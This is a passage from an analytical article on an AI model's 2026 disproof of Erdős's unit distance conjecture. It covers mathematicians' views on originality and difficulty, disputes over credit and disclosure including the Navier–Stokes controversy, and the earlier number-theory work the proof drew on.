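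Results on other problems avoid this ambiguity. Gasarch describes a future in which the disproof remains a rare event, a "perfect storm" of an interesting question, a counterexample and mathematics that was already available. That would suggest that the model had found an unusually suitable problem and lacked a general capacity for original ideas. Proofs that a statement holds in every case would be stronger evidence of originality than more counterexamples. Gasarch would have liked to see whether AI could find Guth and Katz's theorem on distinct distances, which needed new techniques, but models can now read the published proof, so he suggests asking them to improve on it. Counterexamples were already in the minority by October 2026, making up 78 of the 372 results in a large OpenAI release examined in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

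## The view that patience and wide knowledge solved a neglected question

For one evening in May, Timothy Gowers believed that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he thought it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. He explains his relief in the paper by Alon and colleagues, and his reasons support a more reserved view of the result than Shankar's. On that view, the model applied wide knowledge and unusual patience to the neglected question of whether Erdős was wrong.

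A proof of the conjecture seemed to require a major new idea. Guth and Katz had brought unexpected tools into the field that mathematicians went on to use to solve many other problems, but not this one. Gowers would have found it disturbing if a model had come up with an idea of that kind. But he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky, without "deep insight", though he stresses that he is not claiming this is what happened.

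OpenAI reran the problem, and according to Understanding AI, the company's chart shows the model solving it about half the time when given the largest budget of text to work with. That rate suggests the original success wasn't just luck. But a single attempt can run to hundreds of pages and include dozens of abandoned ideas, so the model may still be trying many things until one works.

### Difficulty measured in hints

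Gowers runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving and is interested in what makes a mathematical problem difficult. In discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri, he arrived at a notion he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. By analogy, the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length in bits of the shortest sequence of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it.

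Length alone won't do, because an expert can replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests a measure like

2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof from the hints. With no hints at all, t is the time an expert would need alone, and for the unit distance problem eighty years had not been enough. If the hint is the whole proof written out, t shrinks to the time it takes to read it, but k runs to thousands of bits and 2^k is astronomically large. A proof is difficult on this measure if every compromise between the two is expensive.

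Gowers points out that the formula still ignores the time spent exploring wrong hints. Ten bits allow 1,024 sequences, and an expert who spent a week on each would need about twenty years. The formula also treats all hints of the same length alike, although some are much more surprising than others. He imagines a book that assigns short codes to common advice, in which "look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" might take one bit each. The advice to look for a counterexample is worth more than one bit to someone who is almost sure that a conjecture is true. If that person gives the advice a 1 in 16 chance of being right, for example, it is worth four bits in information theory, and the search grows by a factor of 16 instead of 2.

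### Three hints for the unit distance problem

Gowers's first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample. His second is to generalize the best known construction. He thinks this would lead an expert quite quickly from the Gaussian integers to the fields L(i), with L totally real, that the model used. He asked Will Sawin about the next step, and Sawin proposed a third hint, which is to try number fields of increasing degree but work with prime ideals of bounded size.

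Sawin expected these hints to help an expert a lot, but probably not enough to make the rest an exercise. The expert would still have to show that the class number does not cancel the gain, and find a tower of fields in which the chosen primes split. Gowers guesses that any further hints would be short, because much of what remains was already in the literature and "look it up" is very generic advice. The total length of the hints seems fairly small to him, even after allowing for surprise.

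The hint about increasing the degree may be worth more bits than its wording suggests. Sawin calculated that every fixed field gives Erdős's bound again, so an expert's first attempts would not improve on it. Advice to keep going after that is improbable, and Gowers himself counts improbable advice as worth extra bits.

Understanding AI describes the disproof as somewhat similar to the work of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve a program's numerical score. The same calculation weakens that comparison. Such a search needs small improvements to follow, and here there were none, so the model had to reason about what happens as the degree tends to infinity.

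The estimated number of hints also depends on which expert receives them. A number theorist who works with class field towers might need very few. Combinatorial geometers knew the problem best, but most would need a course in algebraic number theory first.

### The contrast with Guth and Katz

Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed a much longer sequence of hints to find Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances. That proof turns pairs of equal distances in the plane into pairs of intersecting lines in three-dimensional space, following an idea of György Elekes and Micha Sharir. It then uses a polynomial to cut the space into cells and counts the intersections in each cell. Little in a question about points in the plane suggests either step. If he is right, his relief is partly justified, because the model's proof would be of a kind that is easier to find.

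Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has written out either sequence of hints in full. The comparison also depends on the date, because an expert in 2010 needed fewer hints than one in 1990. By the time Guth and Katz wrote their proof, Elekes and Sharir had already translated the problem into one about lines, and Dvir had shown in 2008 how much polynomials could do in such problems.

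A language model can stand in for the expert in a rough experiment. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. This fits Gowers's view that the proof has a short description in hints. But Ma was working after the announcement and could choose a hint that pointed the right way. Someone without the answer would have had to try other hints of the same length, and the term 2^k represents that search.

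### Bloom's four conditions

Thomas Bloom asks why people had missed the construction. He thinks it required several unlikely things to coincide in one good mathematician, who would have to:

1. spend significant time on the unit distance conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to spend a lot of time on them;
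4. know class field theory well enough to see that existing results on infinite towers would finish the argument.

Bloom thinks the model met all four by combining "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a vast array of techniques. He sees the same pattern in earlier AI successes, where the most surprising results came from approaches a person might have dismissed as not worth exploring.

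The conditions explain the long delay well, but the combination may not have been very rare. OpenAI consulted only nine outside mathematicians, and one of them, Tsimerman, had already come close to meeting all the conditions. He knew the number theory and was looking for a counterexample, and mainly lacked the time. Bloom's list also describes only the route that the model took, and people and machines found others once they began to look. Alpöge's one-page argument does not need the last condition. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Mythos found both OpenAI's solution and a simpler one of its own, which Daniel Litt called "a bit worse".

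OpenAI's rewritten chain of thought shows how the model came to consider other number fields seriously. The model first suspects that the disadvantages of working in a larger field cancel the benefit of the additional choices. It continues because, in OpenAI's wording, "I do not know a quick theorem saying the Gaussian case is optimal". A mathematician with other projects would probably want some positive sign of success, not just the absence of a known obstacle, before spending months on such an idea.

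A model can be more patient than a mathematician because it loses less when an attempt fails. Gowers notes that a model has far less need than people do to manage its time, so it can try hard to prove statements that seem unlikely to be true. The quantity of work alone can't be the difference, since a mathematician can fill hundreds of pages with calculations in a few months.

Models are also not always patient by default. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, began giving Erdős problems to public chatbots in December 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems seem easier than they were. Most of a later OpenAI prompt, which led to the proof of another old conjecture, was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT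 just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Some of the persistence that Bloom admires in the unit distance proof therefore probably came from the instructions too.

### What the disproof taught, according to Bloom

Bloom would have found a proof of the conjecture "truly incredible". He was still very surprised by the actual result, but less so when he heard that it was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's.

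He does not think the problem itself was obscure. It was the only discrete geometry problem on his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" list of April 2026. He chose it over the distinct distances problem, a strong contender, because he wanted a natural question that was still open and had resisted proof for decades. So only the attempt to refute the conjecture can be called neglected.

Bloom gave only a "moderated yes" because the counterexample provides no new facts about the structure of point sets with many unit distances, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He expected some people in the field to be a little disappointed, but he also predicted that many algebraic number theorists would soon be examining other open problems in discrete geometry.

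Part of this disappointment would apply to any counterexample, however ingenious, because a counterexample shows that a conjecture is false without showing what is true instead. Nobody knows the correct exponent of u(n), and finding it may still require the structural results that Bloom hoped for.

### Litt on famous problems with short solutions

Daniel Litt offers two explanations for why a well-known problem can stay open for decades and then turn out to have a short solution. The people working on it may have fixed on a poor approach or a false belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. Both apply to the unit distance problem. Litt writes that they should cause "some discomfort" because they suggest that specialization, though understandable, has kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

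His two other examples, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, were both true, and most people who worked on them were trying to prove them. A false belief about the answer therefore does not explain these cases, and the obstacle must have been the choice of method. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* suggests a further cause, which is that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling. If experts expect to fail, few try for long, and the lack of progress confirms the reputation.

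For Litt, one of the main questions about the near future of mathematical research is how common such problems are. He points out that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. The published success rates of such searches were low. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team found four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At that price the search is still worthwhile, but few mathematicians could build a career by solving so small a share of the problems they tried.

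Few of these successes involved important problems. Bloom later selected open Erdős problems for a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. He chose only problems whose solution, positive or negative, would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. All were open in August 2026, and he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then. Famous problems with overlooked solutions were therefore uncommon, though not unique, among the problems that people had tried to solve with AI.

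Litt doubts that the pattern extends easily to his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. The field has so few specialists that nearly every problem in it lacks attention. He also thinks its famous problems can rarely be solved with a clever argument and usually require new theory. Many of his colleagues work on long research programmes instead of single problems. By May, AI had had minimal effect on the field, though he didn't expect that to last.

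### Wood's hypothetical team

Melanie Matchett Wood makes the boldest claim among the more reserved commentators. She believes that if someone had gathered people with the nine's kind of expertise a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in the time the nine spent reading and thinking about the model's solution. That time was short, since the model produced its proof in early May and the nine published their paper on the 20th.

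Tsimerman's failed attempt is weak evidence against her view, since he worked alone and spent little time on it. Her team would have combined his knowledge with that of Sawin, who soon improved on the model's proof.

The closest thing to a test of this view is the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues completed about a week after the announcement. Erdős had published that conjecture in 1976, and it too had a known example to generalize. Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had multiplied a short geometric progression by an interval of whole numbers to get a set with fewer sums and products than usual, but only by a logarithmic factor. Gowers's hints describe the step from this example to the new proof almost perfectly, with boxes of fixed size in place of primes of fixed size.

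The main ideas in this work were almost entirely human, though GPT-5.5 Pro suggested one short lemma. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* credits OpenAI's counterexample with prompting the attempt and describes the model as a sounding board in the early stages. So specialists with the right direction and the right method can refute a famous conjecture in days. Wood's team would have had only the direction, because nobody knew in April that letting the degree grow could work. The four already knew this, and their proof needed much less number theory than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

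Nobody can now check Wood's claim on the original problem. OpenAI had one chance in May, when it could have told the reviewers that the conjecture was false and let them search before showing them the proof. Even that test would have been too easy, because the reviewers would have known that a counterexample existed, whereas Wood's team would have had to keep looking without knowing this. A laboratory with an unpublished disproof of another conjecture could run a fairer test by asking a group of specialists for counterexamples to several open conjectures, only one of which it knew to be false.

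Wood does not dismiss the model on this basis, adding that without its proof nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or bring such a group together, and the experts had no particular reason to agree to spend their time on it. She concludes that mathematicians should perhaps spend more time "playing devil's advocate", as she told Scientific American.

### Whether choosing the direction counts

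Wood's team knows which side to work on, an advantage the model did not have, since OpenAI's prompt asked for a proof or a disproof without favouring either. Gowers's measure counts choosing a side as part of the problem's difficulty, and it was a large part because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Comparing the model with a team that already knows the right side therefore leaves out some of what the model achieved.

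It is less clear that the model chose well by correctly judging that Erdős was wrong. Near the start of the rewritten reasoning, the model notes that a disproof would have to establish something "much stronger than the known lower bound", and nothing in the early pages suggests a hunch that the conjecture was false. The model treated both answers as possible, which was enough because it had time to pursue both. Working on both sides of a question takes a machine at most about twice as much computation as working on one, but a mathematician may have to spend years trying to refute something that everyone believes.

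Choosing a direction was part of the achievement, but it supports the reserved reading more than the claim of special insight, because mathematicians could decide to make the same choice, as Wood recommends.

### Gowers's doubts about his own distinction

Gowers tentatively concludes from his measure that AI may not be about to overtake mathematicians in general, but may have a distinct advantage on certain kinds of problem, where wide knowledge and the ability to keep trying with little effort are enough and the proof does not need too many hints. He then asks whether this is correct and whether it would still be so in two years.

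He can see the distinction lasting only if models, for some fundamental reason, explore the space of possible hints much less efficiently than people do. He finds no obvious sign of this in the model's chain of thought, though he allows that each step may involve more thinking than the text shows. He also doubts that anyone will identify a mathematical ability that people have and models lack in principle. At most, people might still do some things much more efficiently, and he thinks even that is hard to demonstrate just after a model has solved a major open problem.

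He bet that progress would continue, and that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians "will find hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". By 1 August OpenAI had announced ten more results, including solutions to three other Erdős problems. The bet depends on the usual gains in efficiency continuing, so that a smaller model can soon do what a large one does now. Otherwise solving many problems this way might cost too much.

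Gowers thinks that even if AI progress stopped, people would find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems, because proofs that need long sequences of hints are hard for people to find too. He limits this claim to solving problems, since mathematicians do other things. But he guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

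## The view that credit and disclosure are the main problem

Melanie Matchett Wood spends one paragraph of her remarks in Alon and colleagues claiming that a team of specialists could have found the counterexample. In much of the rest, she complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas, and that the public sees this success but not the false proofs that AI systems also produce. Victor Wang asks what companies owe to the mathematicians whose freely available papers their models use. Neither doubts the proof. These concerns apply whether the model found it through insight or by trying many approaches, and they became much more urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem.

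### The citation complaint

Wood writes that if a person had published the disproof without these references, mathematicians would have assumed the author didn't know the earlier work and had found the ideas independently. They can assume this because professional norms require authors to cite whatever influenced them. The assumption fails for a language model, which is "in some sense" familiar with all the previous work. A missing reference may mean that the model rederived an idea or that it used the idea without citing the source.

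OpenAI's staff had already added references to the paper that Wood criticizes, so they were as responsible as the model for the gaps that remained in its citations. Alon and colleagues filled many of these gaps on the day of the announcement, in a paper that names the main precedents in its abstract and cites more than thirty works. The gaps therefore did little practical harm in this case, but filling them took nine specialists, even though the original paper was short.

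Wood expects a more common problem in future, when people write papers that include ideas suggested by AI. They may sincerely believe that an idea is new because the model gave no source for it. Wood asks mathematicians to agree on a rule for this but does not propose one.

### The false proofs that nobody sees

Wood points out that the disproof doesn't show all the times AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. Many mathematicians know of such cases from their own use of chatbots, but most other people don't. She also expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

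Checking proofs in Lean partly guards against persuasive false ones, because the program rejects a false step however well it is written up.

Checking proofs in Lean does not prevent selective reporting. Even if every published proof is correct, readers can't tell how capable a model is unless they know how many problems it tried. The announcement could be the same whether a model solved one famous problem out of ten or one out of a thousand. OpenAI has not published the number of problems tried for its Erdős collection, although Google DeepMind's figures for 353 problems show that it is not hard to provide.

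This complaint also affects the other two views of the disproof, which both depend partly on how often the model fails.

### Wang's "implicit social contract"

Wang cites Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, whose papers on towers of number fields contain a stronger form of a step in the model's proof. He thinks the model's reasoning probably shows that it used their work. He asks whether they had in mind, when they wrote those papers, that an AI might use them to produce headline results, "potentially with significant ensuing financial implications". He also asks whether mathematicians who make their work freely available online want it to be available to AI as well.

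He leaves both questions open, and only the authors can say what they had in mind. He describes the arrangement as a contract because mathematicians usually receive no payment for a research paper, but hope that others will read it, build on it and cite it. Citations help them get jobs and grants. If a model uses a paper without citing it, the author gets nothing in return.

Better citation would therefore answer part of Wang's question, but it would not settle whether a company may use the papers to build a commercial product, or whether the company owes the authors a share of what it earns.

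### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, thirteen days after the disproof, but it grew out of a 2025 workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Silicon Reckoner, a participant's newsletter, first mentioned the drafting in October 2025. Ganapathy, in *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, writes that the drafting lasted eight months and that mathematicians, computer scientists and historians took part. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities wrote the declaration, according to Leiden University (2026), and Silicon Reckoner describes their relations to AI as extremely varied.

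The Leiden Declaration accepts AI as a valuable tool. According to the Lorentz Center's summary, it states that mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work, and calls for clear disclosure of AI use. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists the reliability of automatically generated results and the attribution of results among the declaration's concerns. The recommendations address researchers, organizations, governments and companies, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

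The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* also raises Wang's question about consent. Its headline says mathematicians are telling AI companies to stop using their work without permission. The article's summary is milder, describing a call for mathematicians to confront the use of published research without consent.

The declaration has no legal force, but the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. More than 130 people had signed it by the time of publication, and the number soon reached about 1,500.

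The rule about responsibility is easy to apply to a mathematician who uses a chatbot. It is harder to apply to the disproof, because no mathematician wrote the original argument. The nine outside mathematicians could vouch for their own version, and OpenAI's staff could vouch for the paper they had edited. But nobody could vouch from first-hand knowledge that the model had found its ideas independently.

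### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether they can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company said it would not claim the prize.

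Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working privately on closely related questions for about a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and found the one-page argument about unit distances in June. They used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' chronologies. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge obtained their main results on 15 August, including one for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. On 3 September he heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, and wrote to a mathematician there, who asked for details and offered computing resources.

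According to OpenAI, the company heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It then set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. The group of agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 working at the same time. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. After checking the proof in Lean, OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, who it believed had solved the same problem. It says it offered to release the results together and to recognize their priority.

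Buckmaster describes these conversations very differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster alleges Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster also alleges that when he threatened to make their dealings public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The conversations were private, so outsiders have only the two accounts.

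The accounts agree on the order of events but disagree about how much OpenAI learned. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort and that the rumour turned out to be about these two people.

Even a bare rumour of success is useful because it suggests that a problem is worth attempting. In Gowers's terms, it is a hint. But by OpenAI's account, the rumour did not indicate which result to pursue. The company asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the fluid equations always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.

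OpenAI also argues that its proofs differ significantly from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge. For the Euler equations, even the results differ. OpenAI's agents found a breakdown without any external force on the fluid, while Buckmaster and Alpöge used one. However, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does use an external force. This resemblance does not show that anything leaked, because the approach was already in print. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested, and OpenAI cites their papers. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet.

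An influence through training is harder to rule out. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI then said publicly that nobody had accessed the pair's specific data to solve the problem. It added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, and users of personal accounts can opt out.

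*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that there is no evidence that the pair's private work trained the model. But only OpenAI has the records that could settle the matter, and it says it can't rule out an indirect connection. This makes the dispute more serious than Wood's complaint in May, which concerned published papers that any specialist could look up. Mathematicians who use a company's tools now have to consider that the company might compete with them on the same problem. Executives told reporters that solving this one had cost OpenAI "millions of dollars", far more than almost any mathematician could spend.

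### The Fields Medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of the mathematical community are "severely misaligned". Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the medallists. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite relevant earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

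Some mathematicians thought the medallists were wrong about AI or too lenient toward their own profession. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He doesn't necessarily see it as a fault if an AI's proof takes many people to interpret. Nguyen's argument is relevant to whether people must understand a proof at once, but not to the complaint about citations, since a long proof can credit its sources as easily as a short one.

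In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) accepts the medallists' description of the companies but argues that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. He also finds it ironic that a declaration against haste was itself hasty. Tao had regretted that there was no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, did not sign the medallists' declaration and published his reasons.

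### The Advisory Group and its recommendations

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians chose to set up their own group instead, which AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced on 21 September. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members include Wood, Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid, publish their advice and have no power over any company's decisions.

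Many mathematicians doubted that a group with this origin could be independent, though its advice was not what a company would have written for itself. Hairer (2026), a member of the group, replies in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say.

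The group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its new model's results. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality" of those who replied, though not necessarily a majority.

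The document opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If OpenAI had followed that request in the spring, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have had to wait until outsiders had access to the model.

The remaining recommendations are for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its list for results that nobody yet understands is longer, and two of the items match Wood's complaints from May. A company should cite the papers that first introduced an idea even if its model found the idea independently, so nobody needs to know what the model remembered. It should also explain how it chose its problems and how many others of comparable difficulty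 the model failed to solve.

### How far OpenAI followed the advice

OpenAI released its results on 6 October, a week after receiving the recommendations. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on them, and it followed several at least in part.

| The Advisory Group's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Declined; OpenAI calls continued testing important and says it is working to release the model |
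| Cite the origins of all related ideas and write readable papers | A procedure for revisions and citations; better citations and exposition promised for future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository; the company is still exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of many proofs, with more to follow |
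| For each result, disclose the model, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost | Ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing; the model is called only "an internal frontier model" |
| Report how the problems were chosen and how many the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Fund human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised, with details to come |

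OpenAI did best on the items that machines can largely produce, such as Lean proofs and statistics. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a kind of figure that was missing in May. The company put off much of the work on credit, though the group had said this should not be left to mathematicians afterwards. The ten summaries cover only a small share of the hundreds of results in the release.

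The May release was better in some respects by the same standards. It included the prompt and the model's original answer, and nine mathematicians explained the argument the same day.

The Association for Human Mathematics judged the October release much more harshly. In a statement the next day, AHM (2026) called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring the Advisory Group's central premise, meaning the request to stop testing. OpenAI did reject that request. But the group wrote its detailed advice on the assumption that companies would continue testing, so it is fair to judge the release against that advice too.

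Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about working with companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends sustained partnerships with industry, provided that the mathematics community guides them and they put people, particularly trainees, first.

### Early-career mathematicians

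Students and postdocs have the most to lose if the old system of credit stops working, because they need recognized results to get permanent jobs. Harvard CMSA recommends that universities and funding agencies prioritize training, funding and empowering them. A similar summit in September had already dealt with doctoral education in mathematics.

Better citation and fuller disclosure by companies would not be enough to protect students, because even a perfectly documented machine proof removes a problem that a student might have solved. The participants in the Harvard summit therefore also want universities to change what they reward, since the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is shifting quickly, and to give credit for contributions to large collaborations. Departments could adopt some of their suggestions on review and hiring immediately, though the participants acknowledge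 that the changes may temporarily mean more work for faculty.

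## How much of the proof was already in the literature

Shankar calls the model's idea original, while Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find it. Their disagreement depends partly on how much of the proof other mathematicians had already published. In their abstract, Alon and colleagues write that the argument relies crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect, be attributed to" seven earlier mathematicians. None of the seven developed these ideas for the unit distance problem.

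### Infinite towers

Golod and Shafarevich were working on the question of whether every number field lies inside one with unique factorization. Every number field has a largest extension in which nothing ramifies and whose symmetries over the original field commute. This is its Hilbert class field, and its degree over the original field equals the class number. For example, 6 factors in two ways in Q(√−5), and adding i gives the Hilbert class field Q(√5, i), where factorization is unique. If a Hilbert class field still lacks unique factorization, we can take its Hilbert class field in turn, and so on. If this process always ended, the answer to the question would be yes, but in 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed that it can go on forever.

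This was a setback for factorization, but it gave number theorists useful fields. They are useful because the step to the Hilbert class field leaves the root discriminant unchanged (it is √20, about 4.5, for both fields in the example). Jacques Martinet and others looked for towers with the smallest possible root discriminant.

*Cutting towers of number fields* (Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2019) lowered the record bounds on root discriminants. In its best tower of totally real fields, the root discriminant stays below 857.6, compared with 1,058.6 in Martinet's 1978 tower. Assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, no such tower can have a bound below about 215.3. The simplified disproof works with a bound of 255,255. Number theorists therefore already had towers with much lower root discriminants than the disproof needed, although they had not chosen them to make small primes split.

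### Primes that split at every level

The disproof also needs a prime that splits completely in every field of the tower. Yasutaka Ihara had asked whether infinitely many primes can do this while the root discriminants stay bounded, and Hajir and colleagues proved that they can. Each such prime adds a relation, and the usual form of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem allows only a limited number. They avoided this limit by using an older, more precise form of the theorem, in which some relations count less than others.

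For a group with d generators and r relations, this form uses the polynomial 1 − dt + rt². If the polynomial is negative for some t between 0 and 1, the group is infinite. Each relation has a depth, which measures how large a finite part of the group we must examine to see the relation have any effect. A relation of depth k contributes only t^k to the polynomial, instead of t².

The simplified disproof has five generators and at most six relations. At t = 5/12, the polynomial 1 − 5t + 6t² equals −1/24, or about −0.042. A seventh relation of depth 2 would add 0.174, and the polynomial would no longer be negative anywhere. But a relation of depth 4 would add only 0.030, so the polynomial would stay negative and the group would still be infinite. Instead of that relation, we could add infinitely many, one each of depth 5, 6, 7 and so on, because together they add only about 0.022.

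A prime gives a deep relation if it already splits completely in a large field near the bottom of the tower. Infinitely many primes split completely in each field of the tower, but they quickly become rare. Assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Hajir and colleagues show that at most about √X log X primes below X split completely.

*Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* describes this theorem as the "main driving force" behind the unit distance construction. This overstates the theorem's role, since the simplified proof needs only one split prime and the model's proof uses finitely many. The model's answer describes its own step as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", and the edited text that OpenAI published with it credits a method from a 2001 paper by Hajir and Maire.

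Sawin's improvement also has a precedent. He requires only that some power of each Frobenius element be trivial, and he notes that Hajir and colleagues had already used this idea. They built on a theorem of Wilson about groups to construct an infinite tower in which every Frobenius element has a power that is trivial.

### The pigeonhole argument

The step that sorts ideals into classes resembles an argument in Ellenberg and Venkatesh's 2007 paper *Reflection Principles and Bounds for Class Group Torsion*. They wanted to show that a number field has few ideal classes of certain kinds, such as the 3-torsion classes, whose cube is the trivial class.

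For the field Q(√−D), their argument starts from a fact we already used for Q(√−5). The number x + y√−D has norm x² + Dy², which is at least D unless y is zero. So an ideal of norm below D can't consist of the multiples of one number unless that number is an ordinary integer.

Suppose two split primes p₁ and p₂, both smaller than D^(1/6), have prime ideals P₁ and P₂ whose classes differ only by 3-torsion. Then P₁³ and P₂³ lie in the same class, so the product of P₁³ and the mirror image of P₂³ consists of the multiples of one number. This is impossible because the product has norm (p₁p₂)³, which is less than D. The small split primes must therefore all lie in different classes, even if we count classes that differ only by 3-torsion as the same. If there are about D^(1/6) of these primes and about D^(1/2) classes in total, the 3-torsion contains at most about D^(1/3) classes.

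Ellenberg and Venkatesh also had to show that enough small split primes exist. They compared Q(√−D) with Q(√(3D)), at least one of which always has enough. An older theorem of Scholz shows that the two fields have nearly the same amount of 3-torsion, so a bound for one gives a bound for the other.

Both proofs take quotients of ideals in the same class. Ellenberg and Venkatesh need only one quotient, because one that is too small gives a contradiction, while the disproof needs exponentially many, because each supplies a unit step. The exact size of the denominator matters in the 2007 argument, but in the disproof the quotients only have to share a denominator. Ellenberg and Venkatesh also fix the degree of the field, and their estimates contain unspecified constants that depend on it, so the estimates would be useless for fields of growing degree.

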